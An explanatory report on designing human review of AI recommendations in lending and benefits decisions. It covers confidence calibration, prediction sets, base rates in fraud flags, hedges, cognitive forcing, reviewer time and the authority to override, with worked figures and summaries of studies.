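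When a separate model gives the advice, the language model should work only from that model's logged outputs: the recommendation, the attribution figures and the results of any reruns. Software can then compare every number and input name in the text with the log and remove any sentence containing one that doesn't match. This check would catch an attribution written as 24 points when the log has 14. It might miss the remark about managing money, so staff should also review samples of the text. If the reviewer asks a question that none of the available methods can answer, the screen should show that no answer is available. For a recommendation with two or three main reasons, the bank may need only a fixed sentence such as "Missed payments added 14 points to the estimated risk", which avoids the risk of a language model embellishing the reasons.

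This condition is harder to meet when the language model also gives the advice. The benefits office could reduce the problem by having the language model find the claimant's income and savings in the documents, with a link to each figure, and having a program apply the legal limits. The official could then check both steps. For decisions that require more judgement, the office should label the generated reasons as arguments for the recommendation, not as a record of how the system reached it.

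The screen should also show conflicts between sources before any summary. For the claimant with two income figures, it would show both with their dates and source documents, and the official would find out which is right. The software should look for such conflicts in the records rather than the language model's summary, because the model may omit one of the figures.

Finally, the organisation should keep the exact text that the reviewer saw, because generating it again after a complaint may produce different wording or even different reasons. The record should include the time, the versions of both models, the instructions to the language model, the logged outputs and documents it received, and the reviewer's questions with the answers. If the refused applicant later shows that he had repaid his debt, the bank can check whether the text gave the old figure, left out the repayment, or reported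 it correctly but the officer overlooked it.

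## How should a system show how confident it is?

A confidence display can help a reviewer catch wrong advice only if the system is usually less confident when it is wrong. The confidence figures also have to be accurate, and many systems overstate their confidence. Even accurate figures may not improve decisions, because the cases that are hard for the system are often hard for reviewers too.

### How to check a confidence figure

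Suppose a bank has 1,000 past recommendations from a model and knows the right answer for each. To check the model's probability calibration (whether outputs shown at 90% are right 90% of the time), the bank groups the recommendations by stated confidence and compares that confidence with the share in each group that were right.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Gap | Gap × share of all cases |
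|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 80% | 10 points | 5 points |
| 70% | 300 | 70% | 0 points | 0 points |
| 55% | 200 | 50% | 5 points | 1 point |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and the share correct, weighted by the number of cases in each group. Here it is 6 percentage points. The formula in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025), slightly simplified, is ECE = Σ (n_b ÷ n) × |acc_b − conf_b|, where n_b is the number of cases in a group, n is the total number of cases, acc_b is the share correct in the group and conf_b is the group's average confidence.

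An average error of 6 points does not show how the error varies between groups. A loan officer who believes the 90% figure expects 50 wrong recommendations among those 500 cases, but there are 100. The bank should therefore check each group separately, especially the one that reviewers are most likely to trust.

A model can also have a perfect ECE even if its confidence scores don't help anyone find errors. This model is right in 710 of the 1,000 cases. If it showed 71% every time, its ECE would be zero, but the officer could not tell a doubtful recommendation from a safe one. She also needs discrimination, meaning that right recommendations tend to have higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right recommendation has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

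The screen should make clear what any percentage it shows refers to. Suppose the model estimates a 30% risk of default and the bank refuses anyone above 20%. The model recommends refusal, although seven in ten such applicants would repay. The label should read "risk of default", because an officer could easily take "confidence" to mean the chance that refusal is right.

### Recalibration

An organisation can correct overconfident figures using held-out data, which are cases the developers did not use to train the model. In the simplest method, the bank replaces each group's figure with the share that proved correct, so 90% becomes 80% and 55% becomes 50%. Other methods fit a curve. Platt scaling uses an S-shaped curve with two adjustable numbers, and temperature scaling uses a single number to make all the figures more or less extreme. Isotonic regression is more flexible because it allows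 any curve that never falls as the original confidence rises, but it can fit chance patterns when there are few cases.

Recalibration can greatly reduce the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On a public dataset of loans, Nizri and colleagues used isotonic regression to reduce a model's expected calibration error (ECE) from 6.4 points to 0.6. The model's accuracy hardly changed (80.5% before, 80.6% after).

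However, better-calibrated confidence figures are not always better at separating right outputs from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied language models that chose puzzle pieces from a person's description. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, was right 53% of the time, but the probabilities it computed for its choices averaged 97%. Temperature scaling lowered the average to 53% and the ECE from 44 points to 16, but the AUROC barely changed, from 0.64 to 0.62. Asking the model to state how likely each piece was gave results about as good as scaling did, with an ECE of 15 points and an AUROC of 0.65. An organisation that shows a language model's confidence should find out which of these figures it is displaying, because the unscaled probabilities would have greatly overstated this model's accuracy.

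Recalibration is harder for refusals than for approvals, because a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

### Prediction sets

A prediction set lists every answer that remains plausible instead of giving one answer with a percentage. The usual method, conformal prediction, guarantees that the sets contain the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%.

To build the sets, the bank could take 999 held-out cases with known answers. It scores each case by subtracting the probability that the model gave to the right answer from 1, so a high score means a poor prediction. It sorts the scores and takes the 900th smallest, which might be 0.62. For a new applicant, the set then includes every answer that the model gives a probability of at least 0.38. If the model gives refusal 85% and approval 15%, the set contains only refusal. If it gives them 55% and 45%, the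 set contains both.

The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate, as long as new cases come from the same population as the held-out ones. A poor model produces more sets with several answers. In a yes-or-no decision, a set with both answers amounts to no recommendation. Prediction sets are more useful when there are many options, for example when they narrow an official's choice from twelve benefit categories to three.

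Reviewers may misread the 90% guarantee, which is an average over all prediction sets. Suppose the system gives both possible answers in 400 of 1,000 loan cases. Those 400 sets always contain the right answer, so all 100 errors fall among the 600 sets with a single answer, and only 83% of those are right. A screen that shows one recommendation and "90% guaranteed" would mislead the loan officer about how reliable that recommendation is.

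### Subgroups and changed conditions

Both methods are accurate only on average. After recalibration, the bank shows 80% for the 500 cases in the top group. If 400 of these applicants are salaried and the model is right for 85% of them, while 100 are self-employed and it is right for 60%, then 80% is correct overall but 20 points too high for the self-employed. Prediction sets can fail in the same way. If they contain the right answer for 93% of 900 salaried applicants and 63% of 100 self-employed ones, they still reach 90% overall.

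The bank can calibrate each group separately if it has enough cases. With only 100 self-employed applicants, a rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 10 points. The bank would also have to know which groups to check, and the model may be unreliable for a group that nobody has thought of.

Calibration can also go out of date. If interest rates rise and more borrowers default, the pattern of past errors stops applying, and the guarantee on prediction sets no longer holds because new applicants differ from the held-out ones. The screen would look the same. The bank has to repeat the calculation with recent outcomes, but these arrive slowly.

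Many models do not automatically become less confident on unfamiliar cases. *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (Wang, Duell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether various uncertainty scores for a retinal-scan model were higher on images of diseases it was not trained on than on familiar images. Entropy, a common score that measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, had an AUROC of 0.39, so the model was typically more certain about the diseases missing from its training data. Combining several models gave 0.50, which is chance. The paper's own method, designed partly to detect unfamiliar inputs, reached 0.98.

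A system can also stay confident when it is wrong about familiar cases that are easy to confuse. When Poelitz and colleagues added similar-looking puzzle pieces, the error rate rose from 19% to 50%, but the models' stated uncertainty barely changed. With images of the board, the models' first choice changed in 38% of cases, mostly to a similar piece, and their confidence in the new choice was almost as high. A benefits system that confuses two claimants with the same name and street could be just as confident about the wrong person.

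### Why most flags can be wrong when accuracy is 95%

Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for confidence in a single case, especially when a system looks for something rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 benefit claims are fraudulent. A detector catches 90% of the fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. It classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, but only 180 of the 670 claims it flags, or 27%, are fraudulent.

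| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The detector classifies 9,490 claims correctly, so its accuracy is about 95%. A detector that never flagged anyone would be 98% accurate but would catch no fraud. Only 180 of this detector's 670 flags are correct, or about 27%, because the 5% of honest claimants it wrongly flags outnumber all the fraudulent ones.

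The screen should show that about 27 of every 100 flagged claims turn out to be fraudulent. An official who has read that the system is 95% accurate may otherwise assume that a flagged claimant is almost certainly cheating. If the detector produces scores, the office should calculate this rate separately for high and low scores, because high-scoring claims may be fraudulent more often.

A 27% chance of fraud is still more than 13 times the average, so the flag is a good reason to ask for another document. But it is a very weak reason to suspend payments, because nearly three out of four suspensions would be wrong.

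The figure also depends on how common fraud is. If only 1% of claims are fraudulent, the same detector produces 90 correct flags and 495 wrong ones, so about 15% of its flags are correct. An office that buys a detector can't rely on the supplier's figure from another region or an earlier year.

### Percentages, words and other formats

| Format | Example | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "80% confidence" | Easy to compare with results | People disagree about what counts as high |
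| Frequency | "Right in about 8 of 10 similar cases" | Makes clear that some will be wrong | "Similar" may be unclear |
| Band | "High", "medium" or "low" | Quick to read | Hides differences within a band |
| Verbal hedge | "The income figure may be out of date" | Can identify the doubtful fact | Often vague, and may appear beside right advice |
| Prediction set | "Grant or refuse" | Keeps alternatives visible | People may misread the guarantee |
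| Known limitation | "Less accurate for self-employed applicants" | Warns about a whole group | Does not identify the wrong recommendations |

A screen could combine these formats by showing "High: right in about 8 of 10 similar cases", which is quick to read and less open to interpretation than the word alone. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* that one study treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium, which is partly why they chose bands for their own experiment.

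In that experiment, 184 people solved 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. Each piece of advice had high, medium or low confidence. When right advice had high confidence and wrong advice had low confidence, people's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. When the confidence levels were reversed, accuracy rose by only 2 points. People often accepted wrong advice that had high confidence and rejected right advice that had low confidence.

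The 20-point gain is more than a bank should expect from good calibration. Fregosi and colleagues called confidence calibrated only if it was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong, in every case. A model with perfectly calibrated probabilities will still be wrong in one of every ten cases where it shows 90% confidence. Participants also all saw the same advice and confidence for a given puzzle, so differences between the puzzles may account for part of the result.

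Participants' ratings would have been a poor guide to which display worked. On a four-point scale, they rated high-confidence advice more useful than low-confidence advice (2.48 vs. 1.87). They rated advice whose confidence matched its correctness only slightly more useful than advice whose confidence did not (2.21 vs. 2.09).

### Why an accurate figure may not improve decisions

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) reports an influential early experiment with 72 participants. The model's confidence was shown as the number of times out of ten that it would be right. People followed the model more when its confidence was high, as the researchers had hoped, but their decisions did not become more accurate. The cases where the model had low confidence were hard for people too, so their own judgement was no better than the advice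 they rejected. A second experiment, on explanations, had only nine participants, too few to settle much.

In the 200 of the 1,000 loan cases where the model's confidence is lowest, it is right half the time. If loan officers ignore the model in those cases and are also right half the time, the bank gains nothing. If they are right 70% of the time, they make 40 more correct decisions, and accuracy across all 1,000 cases rises from 71% to 75%. The gain depends on whether the officers have information the model lacks, for instance from an applicant's letter or a phone call.

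Information missing from the model's data can also make an accurate confidence figure misleading for one applicant. The model may be right in 85% of cases with similar data, but if the loan officer knows that this applicant has just repaid his largest debt and the repayment is missing from the model's data, the 85% no longer applies to him.

People do not take percentages at face value. Nizri and colleagues ran two experiments, one with 150 people using rain forecasts and one with 175 acting as loan officers. Each person saw 20 cases and their real outcomes. Some saw a model's original probabilities, and others saw recalibrated ones. Recalibration alone did not significantly change how closely people's decisions followed the probabilities or how much they trusted the model.

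Another group saw recalibrated figures, which the researchers had adjusted for the way people perceive probabilities. According to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people judge risk, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. The researchers modelled this effect with the formula w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), where p is the stated probability, w(p) is how likely it feels, and γ is 0.71, an earlier estimate for people in the United States. By this formula, 90% feels like about 79% and 10% like about 17%, so a system would have to show roughly 90% to convey a confidence of 79%.

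People's decisions followed these adjusted figures more closely in both experiments, though their trust ratings again stayed about the same. But the researchers measured how closely decisions matched the figures, not how many of them were right. Nizri and colleagues also cite work by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which an AI that overstated its confidence improved people's accuracy.

A bank should be very cautious about such adjustments. An officer who tracked the cases marked 90% would find only 79% were right, and would have good reason to distrust the display. An applicant who challenged a refusal could also ask why the bank had shown its staff a figure it knew to be false. Showing the true frequency and training staff with examples is slower, but it avoids both problems.

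### Hedges help only on the right cases

A verbal hedge, such as "I'm not sure", can make people more careful with both right and wrong advice. Poelitz and colleagues showed 210 people recorded conversations in which an AI followed someone's instructions to place puzzle pieces. Participants, most of whom could not see the board, judged whether each piece was right and chose whether to accept the move.

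| What participants saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Message, description and hedges on wrong moves only | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| Message, description and hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

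The well-placed hedges worked, but to place them the researchers had to know which moves were wrong, and no real system has this information. When they used the AI's own uncertainty instead, people accepted slightly fewer wrong moves and far fewer right ones than with the description alone. On the moves in this study, the AI's stated confidence was no better than chance at separating right moves from wrong ones.

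If a system were right in 800 of 1,000 cases and people responded in the same way, adding these realistic hedges to the description would prevent about 14 wrong acceptances and cause about 148 wrong rejections. Raising the threshold for a hedge would reduce wrong rejections but increase wrong acceptances. To reduce both, an organisation needs a signal that predicts errors better.

The precise description was more useful. It reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points and left acceptance of right ones almost unchanged, probably because people could compare it with the instruction. A benefits system could similarly show "Income used: £1,720, from the March tax record" rather than a general warning that it may make mistakes. However, the participants judged recordings, so their choices had no consequences.

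### Explaining where the uncertainty comes from

An explanation of uncertainty tries to show why the model is unsure, whereas a feature attribution usually explains the prediction. *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (Newen, Bodemer and colleagues, 2025) compared a visual explanation with plain accuracy figures. All 196 participants saw the figures for two models that recognise handwritten digits. About half also saw a map of the whole dataset, which marked where each model was certain or uncertain, with individual digits as examples. The map was a global explanation and the digits were local ones.

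People with the visual explanation trusted the better model more, but so did people who judged models from the figures alone. The visual explanation did not make people more satisfied (p = 0.248). The paper describes a small increase in mistrust as statistically significant, although the p-value of 0.070 is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Participants rated the models but did not use their advice, so the experiment did not test reliance.

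The participants' comments suggest a risk with global displays. Of the 85 who explained how they had judged the models, 36 looked at the number of certain or uncertain points, and 29 looked at whether the labels on the examples made sense. An overconfident model would have few uncertain points, so the first group could easily prefer it.

The medical study by Wang and colleagues produced explanations that could help a reviewer decide what to check. Their method trains a model to rebuild each case from the model's internal summary of it. A large error suggests an unfamiliar case, and errors count more for details that matter to the prediction. In one example, a lung cancer model wrongly predicted cancer for a 71-year-old man, and the method traced about half of its high uncertainty to the answer "yes" under "smoker". An oncologist commented that the model needed data on how much he smoked.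 A loan system might likewise trace its uncertainty to a six-month-old debt figure, and the loan officer could ask for a newer one.

There is still little evidence that explaining a system's uncertainty helps. In one study, five medical experts assessed nine predictions about blood cells, six of which were wrong. When they saw only an uncertainty score, they agreed with the wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. After they also saw an explanation of the uncertainty, they tended to report more confidence in the right predictions and less in the wrong ones that had high uncertainty.

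The results were mixed when the model was wrong but had low uncertainty, which is when a confidence display is most likely to miss an error. In four responses, experts became more confident in a wrong prediction because the explanation matched their own doubts. Experts always saw the explanation second, so some may have changed their opinions because they looked at the image again.

### Telling users about known limitations

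A provider can describe a system's weaknesses before people start to use it. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested this with 418 people in the UK, who judged 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Beforehand, one group saw no examples, and three others saw confident examples, unconfident examples, or both. A fifth group saw both and also learned that rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the prediction.

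Only the warning about these limitations had a reliable effect, and it was small. People who read the warning rated their trust in individual predictions significantly differently from people who saw no examples, but how well those ratings matched the AI's performance differed in only half of the analyses. The two groups' overall trust in the system did not differ once the researchers adjusted for pre-existing differences. People's ratings also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases.

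The cases people saw mattered much more than the information they were given beforehand. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. The set explained about 31% of the variation in how well trust in individual predictions matched the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the information. Ventura and colleagues take this as a sign that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

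Part of it may be arithmetic, because someone who rates every prediction at 70 will look well calibrated if the AI was right 70% of the time in their set, and badly calibrated if it was right 50% of the time. The sets explained only about 6% of the variation in the ratings themselves, which suggests that people did not adjust their ratings much. They also never learned which predictions were wrong.

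A general warning is therefore unlikely to be enough for a loan officer. Showing the limitation when it applies would be more useful, for example: "This applicant is self-employed. Recommendations for self-employed applicants are right in about 65% of cases." This would give her a reason to check this file more carefully without making her more suspicious of all the others.

### When to withhold a recommendation

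A system can also abstain, showing the reviewer the documents but no recommendation. Across all 1,000 of the bank's loan cases, the model's recommendations are 71% accurate. If the bank withholds the 200 least confident recommendations, the remaining 800 are 76% accurate. If it shows only the 500 most confident, those are 80% accurate. Accuracy rises only because the less confident cases are left out, and someone still has to decide those cases.

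The bank should therefore compare reviewers who see the low-confidence recommendations with reviewers who decide similar files without them. If the second group makes better decisions, the bank should withhold the recommendations. If both groups do equally badly, withholding them will not help, and the bank needs better information about those applicants.

A system should withhold its recommendation, whatever the confidence figure, if an essential document is missing, if two records conflict on a fact that could change the result, or if the organisation has never tested that type of case (perhaps applicants whose income comes entirely from abroad). The confidence figure cannot be trusted in these cases because it may be just as high as usual.

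The organisation has to program these rules itself. In the puzzle task, language models seldom asked for clarification when they should have been unsure. When shown images of the board, GPT-4.1 asked on 3.5% of turns, GPT-5 on 16.7% and the newer GPT-5.5 on 6.2%.

When a system makes no recommendation, it should show the reviewer why, for example "No recommendation: the payslip and the tax record show different incomes." A blank space could look like a technical fault, and in a fraud detection system officials might think it means the system found no sign of fraud. The message should also not suggest that the applicant has done anything wrong.

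Reviewers need more time when the system withholds its recommendation. If each of the 200 loan files takes ten extra minutes, the bank needs about 33 more hours of staff time. The bank should also check which applicants are affected. If self-employed applicants receive no recommendation far more often than salaried ones, they may wait longer for a decision, and the bank should assign enough staff to their files. It should still record the recommendations it withholds, so that it can later check whether reviewers did better without them.

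## Where in the decision process should advice and explanation appear?

Making people think before they accept AI advice can reduce over-reliance. But it takes time, and in one influential experiment it did not raise the overall share of correct answers. It will achieve little in an office where reviewers have too many files or where managers discourage overrides.

### Five arrangements

A bank can show the loan officer a recommendation at several points in her work, or give her the evidence without one. The times in the table are rough estimates.

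| Arrangement | What the reviewer does | Main benefit | Extra time | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice at once | Opens the file and the advice together, then decides | Speed | None | She looks for evidence that fits the advice |
| Own judgement first | Reads the file, records a decision, sees the advice, then confirms or changes her decision | An independent view and a record of it | One or two minutes per file | Careless first answers, or reluctance to change them |
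| Advice on request | Reads the file and opens the advice if she wants it | Help when she feels unsure | Very little | Confident mistakes go uncorrected |
| Evidence without a recommendation | Reads the facts for and against each result, then decides | No recommendation to accept automatically | Several minutes per file | The choice of facts steers her |
| Routing by confidence or stakes | Gives some files a quick review and others a full one | More time for doubtful or serious cases | Depends on how many files get a full review | Confident errors get only a quick review |

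Showing the AI's advice immediately suits decisions that a reviewer can check in seconds, such as whether a claimant's savings exceed a legal limit. It is riskier when the reviewer has to weigh evidence. For example, a loan officer who has already seen the AI's advice to refuse a loan may give too little weight to a letter about a debt the applicant has repaid.

Experience does not necessarily protect people from being misled by wrong AI suggestions. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) describes a study in which 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with AI suggestions. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, and the errors misled experienced radiologists too.

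With advice on request, the officer works alone until she asks for help. People ask when they feel unsure, so they can miss advice that would correct them when they feel sure but are wrong. In the earlier example of 200 loan cases, the model was right and the reviewer wrong in 45. If reviewers felt sure of their own answer in 20 of those and never opened the advice, the bank would miss up to 20 corrections. Other reviewers may open the advice every time out of habit, which has the same effect as showing it immediately.

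### Cognitive forcing

Cognitive forcing is an interface step that makes people think before they accept advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and pause before they settle on a diagnosis. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested it with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. In 75% of cases, a simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove.

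Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation at once. In the three cognitive forcing designs, participants had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows how well they chose the ingredient to remove.

| | Followed the AI when it was wrong | Right when the AI was wrong | Right across all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 49% | 42% |
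| Suggestion at once | 64% | 8% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 48% | 27% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing clearly reduced over-reliance, although people who had no AI still did much better on the questions that the AI got wrong. Those questions were a quarter of the total, so a gain of 19 points on them should have raised the overall score by almost 5 points, but the score rose by only 1. This suggests that people also rejected more of the AI's correct suggestions. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show whether it is better to ask for a judgement first or just to make people wait.

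The experiment provides weaker evidence that users disliked the forcing designs than some later papers suggest. Later papers often cite it for a trade-off between better decisions and users' comfort, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, describes the most effective designs as often frustrating, complex or cumbersome. People in the experiment did find the forcing designs more complex, but on five-point scales, average trust (3.72 with forcing, 3.91 without) and willingness to use the system often (3.62 and 3.78) did not differ significantly. The main sign of dislike is a correlation in which people who trusted and liked the system more did worse when it was wrong. They may have disliked the designs that made them think, or they may have liked the AI because they had not noticed its mistakes.

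Cognitive forcing also helped some people more than others. Buçinca and colleagues measured how much participants enjoyed demanding mental work. Among those who enjoyed it more, the share of fully correct answers to questions that the AI got wrong rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, a rise that could be due to chance. A bank that tests such a design should therefore look at individual reviewers as well as the average.

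### Own judgement first is not always enough

*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) compared six interface designs in an experiment with 108 people without medical expertise, who judged which of two meals was better for someone with type 2 diabetes. For each of 20 questions, participants first answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change theirs, then saw one of six kinds of support and could change their answer again. The support was a written explanation, a labelled picture, confidence figures, a request to rate their own and the AI's confidence, questions to think about, or a chart of past performance.

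The counts from the middle step show that making a judgement before seeing the AI's answer can do little to help people tell whether that answer is right. When participants were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their right answer in 94 of 203 cases (46%). When they were wrong and the AI was right, they switched in 200 of 481 cases (42%), so they were no more likely to accept the AI's answer when it was right than when it was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 65% to 68%, while the AI alone was right 78% of the time.

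Of the six kinds of support, confidence figures had the clearest positive result, with accuracy increasing within that group (p = 0.004). But the group had only 18 people, and they also saw an estimate of how likely they were to be right themselves. The language model that produced this estimate had been given the correct answer in its instructions, so the estimate may have given participants a hint that no bank could provide.

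The questions to think about are the type of support closest to cognitive forcing, but the paper reports contradictory effects for them. One passage reports that people relied on the AI more appropriately after seeing the questions, and a later passage reports the opposite.

The support also came late. One participant said, "I had already made my mind up by the third phase." A bank that wants loan officers to use an explanation or a document should probably show it before they change or confirm their decision.

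Recording a first judgement can still be worth the time because it shows the bank how its staff decide without the advice. If it takes ninety seconds per file, it adds an hour for every forty files. Reviewers under pressure may enter the first thing that comes to mind, since they know they can change it. The bank can detect this by checking whether the first judgements are much less accurate than those of colleagues who decide similar files without advice.

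### Evidence for and against

A system can also list the facts for and against each result and leave the conclusion to the reviewer. Miller proposed such a design in 2023 and called it evaluative AI. For the loan applicant, the screen might list two missed payments and a high debt ratio as reasons to refuse, and the repaid debt and five years with the same employer as reasons to approve.

The officer then has no recommendation to accept without thinking, but the system still chooses the facts and their order. If it lists four reasons to refuse and one to approve, she may treat the list as a recommendation. If it always gives two reasons for each, a clear case may look doubtful.

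The bank would also lose a recommendation that may be better than its staff's judgement. In the 200 loan cases, the model alone was right in 160 and the reviewers alone in 140. With a list of evidence, the reviewers would have to decide at least 20 more cases correctly to match the model. This arrangement makes most sense where the model is not very accurate, or where the reviewer has information that the model lacks.

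### Assistance that adapts to trust

Srinivasan and Thomason tested a related design that chose explanations based on a person's trust in the AI. Participants rated their trust from 0 to 10 after each case. If they gave a 9 or 10, the next recommendation came with a counter-explanation, which gave reasons the recommendation might be wrong. If they gave a 4 or less, it came with an explanation that supported the recommendation.

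The participants were doctors who made diagnoses, as described earlier, and laypeople who answered science questions (30 per condition). When they initially disagreed with the AI, counter-explanations reduced over-reliance by 10 to 23% when trust was high, and supporting explanations reduced under-reliance by 13 to 31% when trust was low. In another test, a small language model gave the advice on the science questions. Over-reliance fell from 56% to 42% when trust was high, and under-reliance fell from 65% to 44% when trust was low.

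The same explanations helped less when people saw them every time. Always showing doctors supporting explanations made them less accurate. When the AI was overconfident, people with high trust in it did worse if they always saw counter-explanations than if they saw no explanation. If a bank lists reasons for and against on every screen, its staff may soon stop reading them.

Srinivasan and Thomason also found that making people wait ten seconds after they saw the advice reduced over-reliance when their trust was high. When trust was low, a ten-second message that the AI was thinking, shown before the advice, did not help. The message was false because the AI did no extra reasoning, so a bank should not use it even if it did help.

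This method would be difficult to use in an office because it requires a measure of how much the reviewer trusts the system. The researchers tried five ways to predict trust from earlier cases, and none reliably detected high or low trust. The bank could ask reviewers to rate their trust after every file, but they would probably find this tiresome and might worry about how their manager would use the answers.

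High trust is not always a mistake, because a reviewer should usually follow a model that is much more accurate than she is. The bank could show the reasons against a recommendation only for groups where the model has a poorer record, such as self-employed applicants. This would not require measuring anyone's trust, but the bank would have to test whether it works.

### Routing by confidence or stakes

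Routing lets a bank spend less time on some files and more on others. If it routes by confidence, the least confident recommendations get a full review and the rest get a quick one. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the 200 least confident include 100 errors and the other 800 include 190, so about two thirds of the errors would get only a quick review. The bank should also give a full review to a random sample of the confident recommendations, or it will not find out what the quick reviews miss.

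The Data Protection Supervisor warns that a system may not pass a difficult case to a person, even when it detects high uncertainty, unless someone has built in a way to do so. Organisations sometimes assume that the system will hand over such cases.

Routing cases by stakes gives large loans or benefit suspensions a full review because mistakes there do more harm. But extra effort does not necessarily improve decisions. In *Raising the Stakes*, Johnson (2026) asked people recruited online to diagnose a fictional disease from images of 3D creatures. Each person judged 40 images alone and then again with AI advice, which was wrong for 12 of the images.

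The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and that they could lose a £1.50 bonus if they made too many mistakes. The high-stakes group read that it was life-threatening and that they could lose £4.50, with a stricter accuracy target. Everyone received the full £4.50. With AI advice, people in the high-stakes group took longer but were no more accurate. When the AI was wrong, they made significantly more wrong diagnoses than the low-stakes group.

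In the low-stakes group, people who took longer were more likely to keep a correct judgement when the AI was wrong. Higher stakes weakened or reversed this pattern. Johnson suggests that people who are unsure of their own judgement may defer to the AI under pressure.

The study analysed only 52 people. Both groups gave the task the highest median rating for importance, so it is unclear whether the stakes felt different to them. The result is still a reason not to send serious cases to reviewers with only an instruction to be careful. They also need a way to check the advice, such as the applicant's documents or a phone call.

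### Nine minutes per claim

The fraud detector described earlier flags 670 of 10,000 benefit claims, of which 180 are fraudulent and 490 honest. If the office has 100 staff hours to review them, officials have about nine minutes per claim. If phone calls and absences take up a fifth of those hours, they have about seven.

Suppose an official with nine minutes clears 70% of the honest claimants and confirms 80% of the frauds. With 25 minutes, they get 90% of each group right. Suppose also that a higher threshold would flag only 240 claims, half of them fraudulent.

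| Choice | Claims to review | Minutes per claim | Staff hours | Frauds confirmed | Honest claimants penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current threshold and staff | 670 | 9 | 100 | 144 | 147 |
| Higher threshold | 240 | 25 | 100 | 108 | 12 |
| Current threshold, more staff | 670 | 25 | 279 | 162 | 49 |

With the higher threshold, the office confirms 36 fewer frauds but penalises 135 fewer honest people. To get the better reviews without changing the threshold, it would need almost three times as many hours. These success rates are invented, but an office could measure its own by giving officials test cases with different time limits.

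A lower threshold could even reduce the number of frauds that officials confirm. If the detector flagged twice as many claims, officials would have only four and a half minutes for each and might miss frauds they would have caught with more time. The people who set the threshold should therefore know how many hours officials have for reviews, and change the threshold when staff leave or the number of claims rises.

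If officials spend two minutes on each claim recording their own judgement before seeing the detector's advice, this takes 22 of the 100 hours and leaves about seven minutes per claim for the rest of the review. Their judgement may still not be independent, because they know the detector flagged every claim in the queue. The office could mix in some unflagged claims so that officials can't tell which were flagged. Adding one for every five flagged claims would mean 134 more files and about 20 more hours of work, but the office would also learn how much fraud the detector misses.

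### Authority to override

An official who has enough time may still be unable to reject the advice. The Data Protection Supervisor lists twelve common assumptions about human oversight and gives a counterexample to each. One assumption is that people who are allowed to override a system can actually do so.

Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment offices used an algorithm that sorted jobseekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to change the category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to do so. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

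Another assumption is that reviewers will want to protect the people affected. Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and produced debt notices when the two did not match. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review because management set targets for the number of notices, which more information on the screen would not have removed.

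A third assumption is that a decision is not automated if a person makes the final choice. The Data Protection Supervisor recommends that organisations treat a system as if it were making the decisions alone when reviewers rely heavily on its recommendations. The Supervisor presents this as practical advice rather than an interpretation of the law.

These examples show that oversight can fail even when the rules give reviewers enough power. They do not show how often it fails, because they were chosen to illustrate problems. The report also offers little evidence of how much difference each of its recommended measures makes.

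An organisation can still remove the obvious obstacles to overriding the system, such as a rule that only overrides need a manager's signature. Managers should also not set a target for how often reviewers agree with the system, or count an override against a reviewer merely because the recommendation later proves right.

If a loan officer can accept a recommendation with one click but must spend three minutes explaining a rejection, she has a reason to accept it when she is busy. The Data Protection Supervisor's list of training topics mentions an explanation only for rejected outputs. It would be better to ask for the same short note in both cases, naming the document or figure that decided the matter. Some reviewers will paste in a standard phrase, so someone should compare a sample of the notes with the files.

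### A second reviewer

A second person can review a decision after the first has made it, or both can assess the case separately before comparing results. The Data Protection Supervisor considers sequential review suitable when there is time to reflect. Separate assessment prevents the first person's opinion from influencing the second person's.

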